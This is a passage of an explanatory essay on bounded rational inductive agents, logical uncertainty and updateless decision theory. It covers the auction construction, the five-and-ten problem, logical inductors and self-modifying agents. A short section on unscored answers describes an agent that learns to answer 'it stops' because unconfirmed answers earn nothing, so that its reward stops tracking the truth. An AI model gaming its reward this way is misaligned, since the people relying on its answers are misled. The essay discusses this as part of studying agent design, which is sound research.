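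Random testing would also remove the bias, since each method would then face a fair sample of questions. But this requires a source of randomness unrelated to the rewards, and Oesterheld and colleagues prefer a theory that works without one.

### An auction between hypotheses

To show that a BRIA can exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account in an internal currency. In each round:

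- Every hypothesis bids its promise, or everything in its account if that is less.
- The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
- The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
- Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, whether or not it won.

The table follows three hypotheses in the pi game. A is "take x, expect x", B is "take the digit, expect 0.49" and C is "take the digit, expect 0.9". Each starts with 1 unit, and the table leaves out the allowance.

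| Round | x | Bid of A | Bid of B | Bid of C | Winner | Reward | Winner's account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.90 | C | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.10 | B | 1 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.10 | A | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.10 | B | 0 | 1.02 |

C wins the first auction, loses most of its money and can no longer outbid the others. B gains 0.02 over two wins, because it promises slightly less than the digit pays on average. A breaks even every time. Once C is nearly bankrupt, the agent takes the digit when x is 0.3 and the sure payment when x is 0.7.

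C might have had a good method and bad luck, so the allowance gives it another chance. In round n, hypothesis number i on the list could receive 1/(n·i²). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time. But the total for all hypotheses in round n is about 1.64/n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

These two properties explain why the auction meets both requirements. A bid never exceeds the bidder's account, so no account can go below 0, and the hypotheses together can lose no more than the allowances they have received. The winning bid is the agent's estimate, so their losses are the agent's overestimation. The average overestimation per round therefore can't exceed the average allowance, which tends to 0.

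To prove coverage, suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often. In each of those rounds, the hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, so its account must hold less than it promises, and therefore less than 1. But its total allowance grows without bound, so it must have lost almost all of this money in auctions it won. Its record on those tests therefore falls without bound.

### What the theorems guarantee

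By Theorem 1, the auction works for every sequence of decisions and rewards, as long as a program can list the hypotheses one by one and each runs within a common time limit. The auction starts with a few hypotheses and adds more over time, so the agent never runs infinitely many at once. If the limit in round t is proportional to g(t) steps, the agent needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t). The factor q(t) must grow without limit, but the designer can make it grow extremely slowly. The auction is thus a general method for building a BRIA, whereas a bounded-optimal program can be very hard to find.

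Theorem 2 shows why the agent needs more time than the hypotheses it covers. If it tried to cover every hypothesis that takes no more time than it does, one of them could run the agent's own program, recommend an option other than the one the agent was about to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test this hypothesis. It would also reject the hypothesis infinitely often, as long as it infinitely often had at least two options and an estimate below 1. The agent would therefore fail to cover this hypothesis.

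Theorem 3 covers the case where, in every round, the agent could quickly identify an option that pays at least L_t and quickly calculate L_t. A BRIA's average reward in the limit is then at least the average of L_t. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_t. This hypothesis always keeps its promise because the option never pays less than L_t.

This theorem covers questions that a fast method can solve. Suppose the agent must say whether 3 divides a large number and earns 1 for a right answer. The digit-sum rule always works, so a hypothesis that uses it can promise 1 every time. A BRIA with this hypothesis on its list will eventually answer almost every such question correctly, even if most of its other hypotheses guess.

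Oesterheld and colleagues also interpret Theorem 3 as long-run protection against Dutch books. A BRIA that can always choose a known payoff will get at least that much on average. De Finetti's standard forbids even one sure loss, but a BRIA may suffer many, as long as they become insignificant on average.

Theorem 4 extends the guarantee to rewards that are fixed by mathematics but that the agent can't predict. Suppose an option's rewards have means μ_t, such as 1/2 for each digit of pi. The rewards count as random if the average difference between reward and mean approaches 0 on every infinite set of rounds that a sufficiently fast rule can pick in advance. (The printed definition uses a sum instead of an average, but the explanation after it and the proof both need the average.) If the rewards are random in this sense, a BRIA's average reward in the limit is at least the average of μ_t.

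The agent must run within the time limit set for these rules. Its method of deciding when to test a hypothesis is then one of the rules, so its tests can't keep falling on unlucky rounds forever. This makes precise the assumption in the pi game that the tests have no connection with the digits. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are random in this sense, so the conclusion about pi remains conditional.

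If the last digits of certain large primes are also random to fast programs, with 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally common, the option "7" has a mean reward of 1/4. A BRIA that faces a long series of such questions will win a cookie at least a quarter of the time on average. This result follows from the agent's experience, so the agent doesn't have to start with a credence of 1/4.

### How long the long run is

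All these guarantees hold in the limit, and none of them bounds how long learning takes. An agent could answer the first million questions absurdly and still be a BRIA. Oesterheld told Filan that the speed of learning depends on how soon the agent starts to fund the right hypothesis and how much it explores bad ones. A designer can make the agent fund the right hypothesis sooner only by letting it explore bad ones more.

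Suppose the right hypothesis is tenth on the list, has never won an auction and must bid 0.5 to win. It has to save this amount from its allowance. The table compares the allowance of 1/(n·i²) with a larger one, 1/(√n·i²), which also meets the proof's conditions.

| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Rounds before the tenth can bid 0.5 | Limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds | After 1 million rounds |
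|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n·i²) | about 3 × 10^21 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 1/(√n·i²) | about 660 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

With the first allowance, the agent would need more rounds than any real agent will ever face before it tried the tenth hypothesis. The second lets it reach that hypothesis in 660 rounds, but also gives bad hypotheses more money to lose. The order of the list matters a great deal in both cases, and the theory lets the designer choose it.

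The designer faces a similar choice about computing time. For hypotheses that take up to t² steps in round t, the agent can run in time proportional to t² × log log t. The extra factor, q(t) = log log t, has to cover the running time of every hypothesis that takes part, but it is only about 3 in round one billion (using natural logarithms). The agent could therefore run only a handful of hypotheses by then, unless the designer multiplied the factor by a large constant.

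A BRIA also never stops exploring. Oesterheld says that if it has to name a price for a ticket on a fair coin toss, it will name every possible price infinitely often. The share of rounds in which it names a bad price tends to 0, but it never stops naming bad prices entirely. If following a bad hypothesis is disastrous, this exploration will occasionally cause a disaster.

Logical inductors, which keep their credences safe from efficient betting strategies, have an easier task than BRIAs. An inductor can set its credences by letting betting strategies trade with each other. It can then give a new strategy a tiny stake, which barely changes the credences, and see whether the strategy makes money. A BRIA learns nothing about a recommendation unless it follows it completely. In Oesterheld's example, someone who ignores advice to exercise more never finds out whether it was right.

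For some mathematical questions, this restriction is unnecessarily strict. If the robot answers "7" and then learns that the digit was 3, it knows that "1" and "9" would also have failed. It could update its opinion of every hypothesis after each question without following any of them. The auction adjusts only the winner's account for the reward, so it does not use this extra information directly.

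### Answers that nobody scores

The agent learns only from rewards, so someone or something has to provide one after each choice. In the pi game, whoever pays out on the digit must first calculate it. The digit's position doubles every round and reaches about 10^18 by round 60, so scoring the agent takes more and more work, even though the agent itself can remain slow.

If rewards arrive late, the auction can't settle each round before the next one begins, so a hypothesis that promises too much could win many rounds before the first result comes in. The definitions avoid this by assuming that the agent sees each reward before its next choice.

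Some answers never receive a score. Suppose the agent has to say whether various programs will ever stop, and gets a reward of 1 once someone confirms its answer. Someone can always confirm a correct "it stops", but may never be able to confirm a correct "it runs for ever". If unconfirmed answers get 0, the agent may learn to say "it stops" even when most of the programs run for ever. This would maximise its reward, but the reward would no longer measure whether its answers are right.

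The same applies to an open conjecture that nobody settles. An agent can still use what it learned from similar questions that were scored, if one of its hypotheses treats the conjecture like those questions. But no test will ever show whether treating them alike was correct.

### The odds on a single conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It was unproved when Oesterheld and colleagues used it to explain what a theory of bounded rationality can't offer. They claim, without proving it, that no theory could in practice give people the odds at which to bet on the conjecture with their colleagues.

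For the paper's own theory, the claim follows from the definitions. Both requirements concern what happens in the limit, so a single bet can't affect whether an agent meets them if the rest of the sequence stays the same. For example, a BRIA could bet everything tomorrow that Goldbach's conjecture is false and still be a BRIA.

That doesn't rule out a theory that gives guidance here. Bounded optimality evaluates programs by their results, so on a single question it can't distinguish good reasoning from luck. Maximum entropy and reference classes do give credences, but these depend on how the designer sets up the question.

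But some theories would imply odds. One example is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu used to estimate quantities without proof. An even number near the trillionth prime, about 30 trillion, can be written as a sum of two positive whole numbers in about 15 trillion ways, ignoring order. If the two parts were unrelated, as in the first estimate for twin primes, both would be prime in about 1 in 961 cases. That gives about 16 billion pairs of primes, and the corrections for small divisors raise the estimate further.

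N needs only one pair of primes that add up to it, so it would be an enormous coincidence if it had none. Larger even numbers are expected to have even more pairs. Someone who reasons this way should bet on Goldbach's conjecture even at odds very favourable to the other side, despite having no proof and no series of similar bets. This recommendation could still be badly wrong if some unknown structure in the primes prevented such pairs.

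The claim is therefore convincing if it means only that no theory can guarantee good odds on one arbitrary question, and Oesterheld and colleagues need nothing more to justify studying long sequences of decisions. It is too strong if it means that no theory can give a reason to prefer some odds to others.

### From single answers to plans

A BRIA tries to maximise only the reward for its present choice. In Oesterheld's example, a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 days, and under the theory the agent should still choose it. This does little harm if the questions are unrelated, but it is a serious limitation if answering one question affects the next, for example because the agent could spend this round proving a theorem that would help it later.

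If a task divides into episodes of, say, ten steps, the agent can treat the plan for a whole episode as one option. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggests an auction in which hypotheses promise a discounted sum of future rewards, so that a reward of 1 tomorrow might count as 0.9 today. The winner would receive its payment gradually. He had not analysed this in detail, and noted that a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would have to allow for a bad hypothesis winning control halfway through.

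A bidder could avoid such interruptions by buying control of a whole sequence of actions. The forum post *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* explains why this creates new difficulties. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. (Rewards here can exceed 1.) The reward averages 10, so a sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the right to it.

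Suppose an owner must sell if someone offers more than the original price. After heads, another bidder can offer slightly more than 10 and collect 15, while after tails it offers nothing. The first bidder then receives about 10 for heads and 5 for tails, an average of 7.5, so it will no longer bid 10 on day 1, and an alternative action worth only 8 could win the auction. The first bidder could protect itself by making its price depend on the coin, but it would then have to keep track of details that didn't matter to its original decision. If owners don't have to sell, however, a bidder that was rich at the start can hold on to long contracts and use the income to keep better bidders out.

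Little published work seems to have developed the theory further. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) places BRIAs in an older family of learning programs that use internal markets, including John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine". In one design it describes, the winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner, collects any immediate reward and then receives the next winner's bid. Suppose the first step of a plan earns nothing but makes a reward of 1 available on the second step. The second winner may pay 0.9 for that opportunity, so the first winner profits from having prepared it, whereas in the BRIA auction it would have earned nothing.

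Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest using language models as the bidders, with each winner adding a step to a shared chain of reasoning. They also note that trying out large numbers of simple programs is less efficient than the usual way of training neural networks. They list a counterpart of the coverage guarantee for markets of this kind as open work. It would show that the best method gets a fair chance if it starts with suitable funds.

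## When the value of an answer depends on the agent's own choice

The trillionth prime ends in 3 whether the robot says "3" or "7". In other decisions, an option's value depends on what the agent chooses or on what someone expects it to choose. To find the best option, the agent then has to reason about its own choice before making it.

### An offer that defeats omniscience

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two options, which they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer:

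- a₀ pays 1/2 for certain.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this very decision, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent always takes the more valuable option, never chooses at random, and is logically omniscient, so it knows what its own program will output. If it knows that it will choose a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, so it will choose a₁ instead. If it knows that it will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth 0, so it will choose a₀. Either way it does the opposite of what it supposedly knew, so no such agent can exist. This contradiction would remain even with unlimited computation, which would be enough to find remote digits of pi.

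A BRIA rejects a method of answering only after tests show that the method earns less than promised. Over a long series of these offers, it learns to take a₀ almost every time. Taking a₀ always pays 1/2, and taking a₁ always pays 0 because an agent that takes a₁ has not chosen a₀. The hypothesis "take a₀, expect 1/2" therefore always earns the promised amount. As with the sure payment in the pi game, this means the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average in the long run. An agent that takes a₁ in a share s of the rounds earns (1 − s)/2 on average, so s must tend to 0.

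Under the offer, a₁ would have been worth 1 in every round the agent took a₀. But an agent that doesn't randomise can never get this reward, because taking a₁ reduces its value to 0. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore leave the rewards of untaken options out of their theory.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong when nobody is trying to outwit it. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* discusses, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. To compare the two, it considers what would follow from taking each. But it will take only one, and if it can work out which, its reasoning about the other starts from a false premise.

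In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" are both true for an agent that will take the $5. Conditional probabilities also fail when the agent is certain not to take an action. The probability of an outcome given that action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0.

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that makes this mistake. The agent knows its own program and spends some time searching for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the $5 leads to more money than the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The mistake arises from the statement P: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

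1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find. The agent will then take the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half has a false premise and is also true.
4. If P has a proof, then P is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if one can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", one can prove P. So P has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. The agent's reasoning contains no logical error, and further thought won't correct its choice.

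The result partly depends on the order of the search. If the agent instead acts on the first proofs it finds about both options, it takes the $10 in this simple case, because it is easy to prove that each option pays its face value. But when the payoffs are harder to calculate, the misleading proof may be the shortest, since it doesn't require calculating them.

An agent that is somewhat uncertain about its own behaviour avoids the division by zero but may still make the mistake. *Embedded Agency* gives another example, in which an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would then be insane. This is a reasonable prediction about an agent with damaged circuits, but not a reason to prefer the left path.

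### Bets that nothing can settle

Instead of proofs, an agent could use the credences of a logical inductor, which efficient betting strategies can't exploit without limit. An inductor can be built as a market where programs called traders bet on statements and the prices serve as credences. Garrabrant (2017) shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that an agent relying on these credences can still get stuck on the $5.

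Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets heavily that the agent will get $5 if the agent takes the $5, and nothing if the agent takes the $10. The resulting prices make the $5 look better, so the agent takes it. The trader's first bet is correct, and its second is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round, and the other traders have too little money to shift the prices.

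This doesn't break the inductor's guarantee. The price for the $10 is badly wrong, but nobody can profit from correcting it while the agent keeps taking the $5. One commenter suggested giving other traders enough money to keep some credence on every action. Another replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing, because the bet settles only if the agent takes the $10.

Commenters also proposed a repair that works in this example. If the inductor gives a credence of 1 to everything already proved, and its credences are consistent with the logic of "and", "or" and "not", the agent takes the $10. But the repair relies on a proof of what each action pays, so it doesn't help with problems where no such proof is available in time, which are the reason for using an inductor.

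### Forced exploration

The agent could also gather evidence by sometimes taking actions that look bad. In epsilon-exploration, it takes each action with at least a small probability ε, whatever its credences. The rich trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10 while exploring, and the agent learns to take the $10 in all but a small share of rounds. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the rest.

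Exploration, like a BRIA's tests, can occasionally cause a disaster. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it habitually, because other people can predict habits.

In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. If the agent steals once at random to explore, the interviewer may not have foreseen the theft, or may not think a single theft worth punishing. The agent may then find that stealing is profitable. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the program and not hire it.

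Garrabrant's own example resembles Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a small sum in an open one. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and also receives $100 multiplied by a predictor's credence that it will take the $5. The predictor has the same credences as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. If it is 99% sure of the agent's usual choice, the payoffs are:

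| Agent's usual choice | Payoff for taking the $5 | Payoff for taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $6 | $11 |

Within each row, taking the $10 pays $5 more than taking the $5. An agent that learns from exploration therefore moves to the second row and usually gets $11, although it would usually have gotten $104 if it had settled into taking the $5.

For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. In this game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The opponent can't foresee random defections, so at first they earn the agent a high score. As the agent defects more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1.

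Two BRIAs can avoid this outcome, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure alone, which is 1 in this game. Constant cooperation is possible, but to keep it stable, the pair must test the hypothesis "defect, expect 3" in rounds when the other player also defects. The pair could also settle into a pattern where both defect in 99% of rounds and both cooperate in the rest, since each would average 1.01.

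### Should a theory require randomisation?

Theorists use randomness for exploration and also to limit regret, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward the best option would have given. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that always takes a₀ has a regret of 1/2 per round, and every agent that chooses without randomness has some regret. Suppose instead that the agent takes a₀ with probability 1/2, and that a₁ gives a reward of 1 if a separate run of the agent's program, with separate random draws, chooses a₀. Both options then give 1/2 on average, and the regret is 0.

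Oesterheld and colleagues accept that an artificial agent can nearly always randomise. An opponent would need its source code, the exact state of its random-number generator and all its unpredictable inputs, such as video, to predict it. They still object to requiring randomisation, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems, and some agents may have no independent source of randomness.

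They also show that an agent can reduce its regret by lowering its own reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4, while the second would have paid 1, so its regret is 1/4. An agent that always takes the second earns 1/4, the lowest possible reward, but its regret is 0 because the first would have paid the same.

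The Simplified Adversarial Offer gives a milder example. If the agent takes a₀ with probability p, it earns p/2 + (1 − p)p on average, which peaks at about 0.56 when p = 3/4. The choice with no regret, p = 1/2, earns only 0.5, the same as always taking a₀. Randomising can therefore help an agent, but low regret is a poor measure of how well the agent randomises.

### Choosing a policy before learning a fact

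Garrabrant's second obstacle would remain even if the agent knew exactly what each action led to. In his example, the agent knows a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A powerful predictor doesn't know b, but can work out what the agent would do in either case. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large bonus, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 if b had been 0.

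An agent that always takes the $10 never gets the bonus and averages $10. An agent that takes the $10 when b is 1 and the $5 when b is 0 gets $110 in the first case and $5 in the second, for an average of $57.50. But once the agent knows b, it has no reason to follow the better plan. If b is 0, taking the $5 just loses $5. If b is 1, the agent can no longer show what it would do when b is 0.

The same problem arises when people keep secrets. In a card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Once she holds a low card, her best move is to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer a high card whenever she shows nothing, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25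 cents every time.

In updateless decision theory, the agent chooses the response to an observation that looks best according to its original credences, without first updating them on that observation. It considers every situation in which its choice makes a difference. Wei Dai (2009), who proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, works through a case in which a predictor tosses a coin. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

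If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, or $5,050 on average. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An updateless agent therefore pays after heads, even though it can no longer win anything. In ordinary problems, the theory gives the same results as the usual way of updating credences. In Dai's example, an agent must predict the colour of balls drawn from an urn, and its best policy is to base each prediction on the balls that remain.

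Dai's agent also has to estimate what follows from its choice, such as how the predictor's program will respond. Dai leaves this estimate to a "mathematical intuition" component and calls logical uncertainty an open problem. Garrabrant objects that a logical inductor can't easily supply such a component, because its credences don't come from a fixed initial set that the agent could return to.

### A bet on a digit of pi

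*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces the ordinary coin with a logical coin, following another problem by Dai. If the millionth digit of pi is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. The agent can't compute the digit when it forms its policy, but it can before it has to pay.

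With a credence of 1/2 that the digit is odd, a policy of paying has an expected value of

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth $0. If the agent then computes the digit and finds that it is even, paying costs $100 and wins nothing, while refusing costs nothing. The agent's preference has reversed through reasoning alone, without any new observation of the world.

The post's main argument for paying concerns an agent that writes its own successor. The agent can't compute the digit, but the successor will, and the agent receives the winnings. The agent only specifies whether the successor should pay if asked, which is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 on an odd digit and loses $100 on an even one. An agent that accepts bets on unknown digits at even odds should therefore write a successor that pays, even when the digit is as obvious to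 the successor as 2 + 2 = 4. If the agent would itself refuse in the successor's position, it has a reason to change how it decides.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue more generally for selecting a policy in advance. An agent that does this can still choose to respond to each observation as it comes, whereas an agent that decides only after each observation can't always imitate the best policy. They give the example of a blackmailer who threatens to release a costly computer virus, but only targets agents he expects to pay. Once the virus is out, paying $100 million is cheaper than losing $150 million. An agent with a reliable policy of refusing never faces this choice, because the blackmailer leaves it alone.

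One objection to paying is that an agent that has found an even digit would pay for the sake of a world that cannot exist, whereas an ordinary coin could have landed the other way. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that a new logical fact changes the agent's view of which worlds exist, while an ordinary observation only tells it which of those worlds it is in. He thought this was a reason to refuse to pay.

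The terms of the bet may also be unclear. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to decide what the agent would have done after proving that it was even, but no correct proof of that exists. The millionth decimal digit of pi is 1, so a real predictor would face this difficulty. Another commenter proposed that the predictor compare the shortest proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and accept the statement with the shorter proof. This rule could work when the agent's program is simple and the digit is hard to compute. If the digit is easy to compute, the false premise may lead to both conclusions equally quickly.

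Any policy based on a credence of 1/2 also assumes that the predictor didn't choose the digit for its parity. Nobody knows in advance how a fair coin will land, but someone who has computed many digits of pi can offer the bet only on even ones. An agent that always paid would then lose $100 every time. It must therefore estimate how likely the digit is to be odd given that someone has offered this bet, much as the robot had to consider why a stranger was showing it certain proofs.

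*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that theories of this kind are about commitments and don't compete with theories of choice. Separating commitment from choice seems the best way to divide the question. The successor argument gives an agent a strong reason to bind itself to paying before it computes the digit. For an agent that never bound itself, the argument supports paying only if a rational agent should always do what it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to doing. Supporters of updateless theories accept this principle, but someone who rejects it can consistently refuse to pay the $100.

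### Attempts to define a logical prior

An agent that follows its earlier policy needs a logical prior, a set of credences about mathematics that it keeps for this purpose even after it learns the truth. The prior has to describe what would follow if the millionth digit were even and if it were odd, although one of these is impossible. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) reports three attempts to construct one.

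The first attempt builds theories by adding axioms at random and rejects a theory only if it has a short proof of a contradiction. An inconsistent theory can therefore survive if all its proofs of a contradiction are long. But the process can get stuck, because adding an axiom and adding its negation may both allow a short proof of a contradiction.

The second approach scores each theory by its probability of passing a randomly chosen consistency test. A implies B in the required sense if adding B to A doesn't lower the best achievable score. But this can make both B and its negation follow from A, for example when the axioms in A neither prove nor refute B.

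In the third, the agent considers several theories, such as ordinary arithmetic with the extra axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even" and the same with "odd". It samples proofs from them at random, favouring short ones. To evaluate an action, it counts how often each payoff occurs among the proofs that start from "the agent takes this action" and end with a definite payoff. One of the two theories is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, but absurd conclusions have little effect if their proofs are long, because the agent rarely samples them. This is also meant to help with the five-and-ten problem, where the misleading proof should be long because it has to reason about the agent's whole program.

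An agent with this prior would also accept a straight bet on the digit without computing it, even when it had time to. In the notes, the agent therefore chooses a program to run instead of an answer. Suppose there is no predictor, and the bet wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Accepting without computing the digit has an expected value of $4,950, while a program that computes it and accepts only if it is odd has an expected value of $5,000. With the predictor, a program that computes the digit and refuses to pay if it is even gets nothing in either case, so the agent should choose a program that pays.

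The notes call this third attempt successful, but it still depends on how the designer weights the theories and on short proofs being sensible. The objection in *Embedded Agency* that misleading proofs can be short also applies here.

*Universal inductors* tried to use logical induction to build an updateless agent. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits and favours strings with simple descriptions. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this gives no usable logical prior. A short program can generate all the digits of pi, while a string that matches pi for a million digits and then differs needs a longer description. A powerful universal inductor therefore already assigns high probability to the true digits and can't treat the millionth as a coin toss. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) asks instead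 whether a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle would also solve the second. An agent with a trustworthy account of what other strategies would have earned could compare policies without returning to its early credences, but no such account exists yet.

### Can an agent learn that paying is worthwhile?

In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy objects to the usual way of posing these problems, which is to give the agent a model of the world and ask how it should choose. Kosoy argues that the model can't be separated from the choice, because a model is meaningful only if the agent has some way of learning it. For example, an agent that knows a predictor responds to its policy must have learned this somehow.

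An agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly gets more money in the rounds when it takes only the closed box, so it can come to treat this choice as the cause of the money. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise find that a BRIA learns to take only the closed box. In the bet on the digit of pi, by contrast, the agent decides whether to pay only when the digit is even, and paying then always loses $100. Nothing it observes in those rounds could show that paying would have earned it $10,000 in others. A BRIA would learn to refuse, because the hypothesis that recommends refusing and predicts no loss is always correct.

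Kosoy suggests letting the agent commit itself in advance. Suppose it faces a new digit each day and can bind itself before computing the digit. When it does, it gains $10,000 about half the time and loses $100 otherwise, so it can learn from experience that commitment is profitable. She doubts that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve the version without commitment, and doesn't consider that version clearly "fair". The page *Updateless decision theories* on the website Arbital defines fairness more broadly for these theories. Under its definition, a problem can be fair even if the payoff depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

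Abram Demski agrees that learning matters, but replies that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knows much and suffer from them forever. Kosoy answers that commitments should expire after a finite time. Demski points out that it is still hard to decide how long an agent should think before choosing a policy. If it chooses very early, it relies on poor credences, but if it waits, it may already have computed the digit. He also suggests that an agent could learn without ever having met the predictor, by thinking through similar but smaller problems.

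An advantage of Kosoy's position is that anyone can check whether an agent has learned to do well. But it mostly does not cover single encounters, and the designer of a successor may need to choose the policy before any series of bets begins. Demski's suggestion would cover these cases, though he had no general method for it.

### When agents keep their own decision rules

In the successor argument, an agent's wish to replace its own rule is a sign that something is wrong with the rule. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an updateless agent has no such wish. They want to know whether AI systems that can modify themselves would preserve their safety properties, but their theorems apply to agents in general.

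Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally valuable one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't work out its response to every situation in advance, and has to trust later decisions that it can't yet predict.

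In Dai's original theory, an agent chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is the second trial and presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it believes with probability q that its other choice is green, green is worth $10q and red is worth $5(1 − q). It therefore prefers red whenever q is below 1/3, even though two greens would pay more.

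Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent also has no reason to modify itself, if problems of this kind don't arise and several other assumptions hold. The agent needs to know only that it will follow its decision rule, not which actions the rule will select. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes only one response, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it knew the action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. An agent with limited time usually lacks such knowledge, so the theorem doesn't yet apply to the agents for which it would be most useful.

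To extend the result to logical uncertainty, they would start from logical inductors, whose early credences can be almost anything, so honouring a policy based on those credences may be a mistake. For example, the bet on the millionth digit is worth accepting only if the credence in "odd" is above about 0.01. If the inductor's first credence were 0.005, its earliest policy would be to refuse, although a little more computation would raise the value of accepting to $4,950.

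A modified coin bet shows when an updateless agent should use later information. A predictor asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $100 to an agent that would have paid after heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. The agent should therefore use the practice tosses exactly when the predictor's calculation takes them into account.

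Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for information that comes from thinking, so that a poor early credence does no lasting harm. But it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks. They propose treating the agent's whole set of credences as the observation. A statement listing all of these would be far longer than any the inductor has assigned a credence to so far, so they also need extra rules for very long statements. They conjecture that such rules would make a version of the theorem possible, but haven't proved it. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, concludes more pessimistically from his earlier work with Demski that a fully satisfactory way to implement updateless choice is unlikely to exist.

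## What "correct" means for an agent that could always think longer

An agent that takes a payoff of 0.6 instead of a payoff equal to a remote binary digit of pi chooses reasonably, even if it later calculates that the digit is 1. Whether it also chose correctly depends on what "correct" means.

On one view, "correct" works as a heuristic. The correct answer is the one the agent would give after enough reflection, meaning further reasoning without new observations of the world. An agent that aims at this answer has a reason to check its work and usually prefer its later conclusions to its earlier ones. But this definition doesn't settle what the agent should answer now. For example, telling a robot to name the correct digit doesn't help it choose one if it has ten seconds and can't count the primes in that time.

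Mullen (2018) proposes that an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make. The robot is certain that it can decide to say "3" and that it can decide to say "7". It isn't certain that it can decide to say the correct digit, because it doesn't know which digit that is. On this account, saying "3" is one of the robot's options but giving the correct answer is not, although both would win the cookie.

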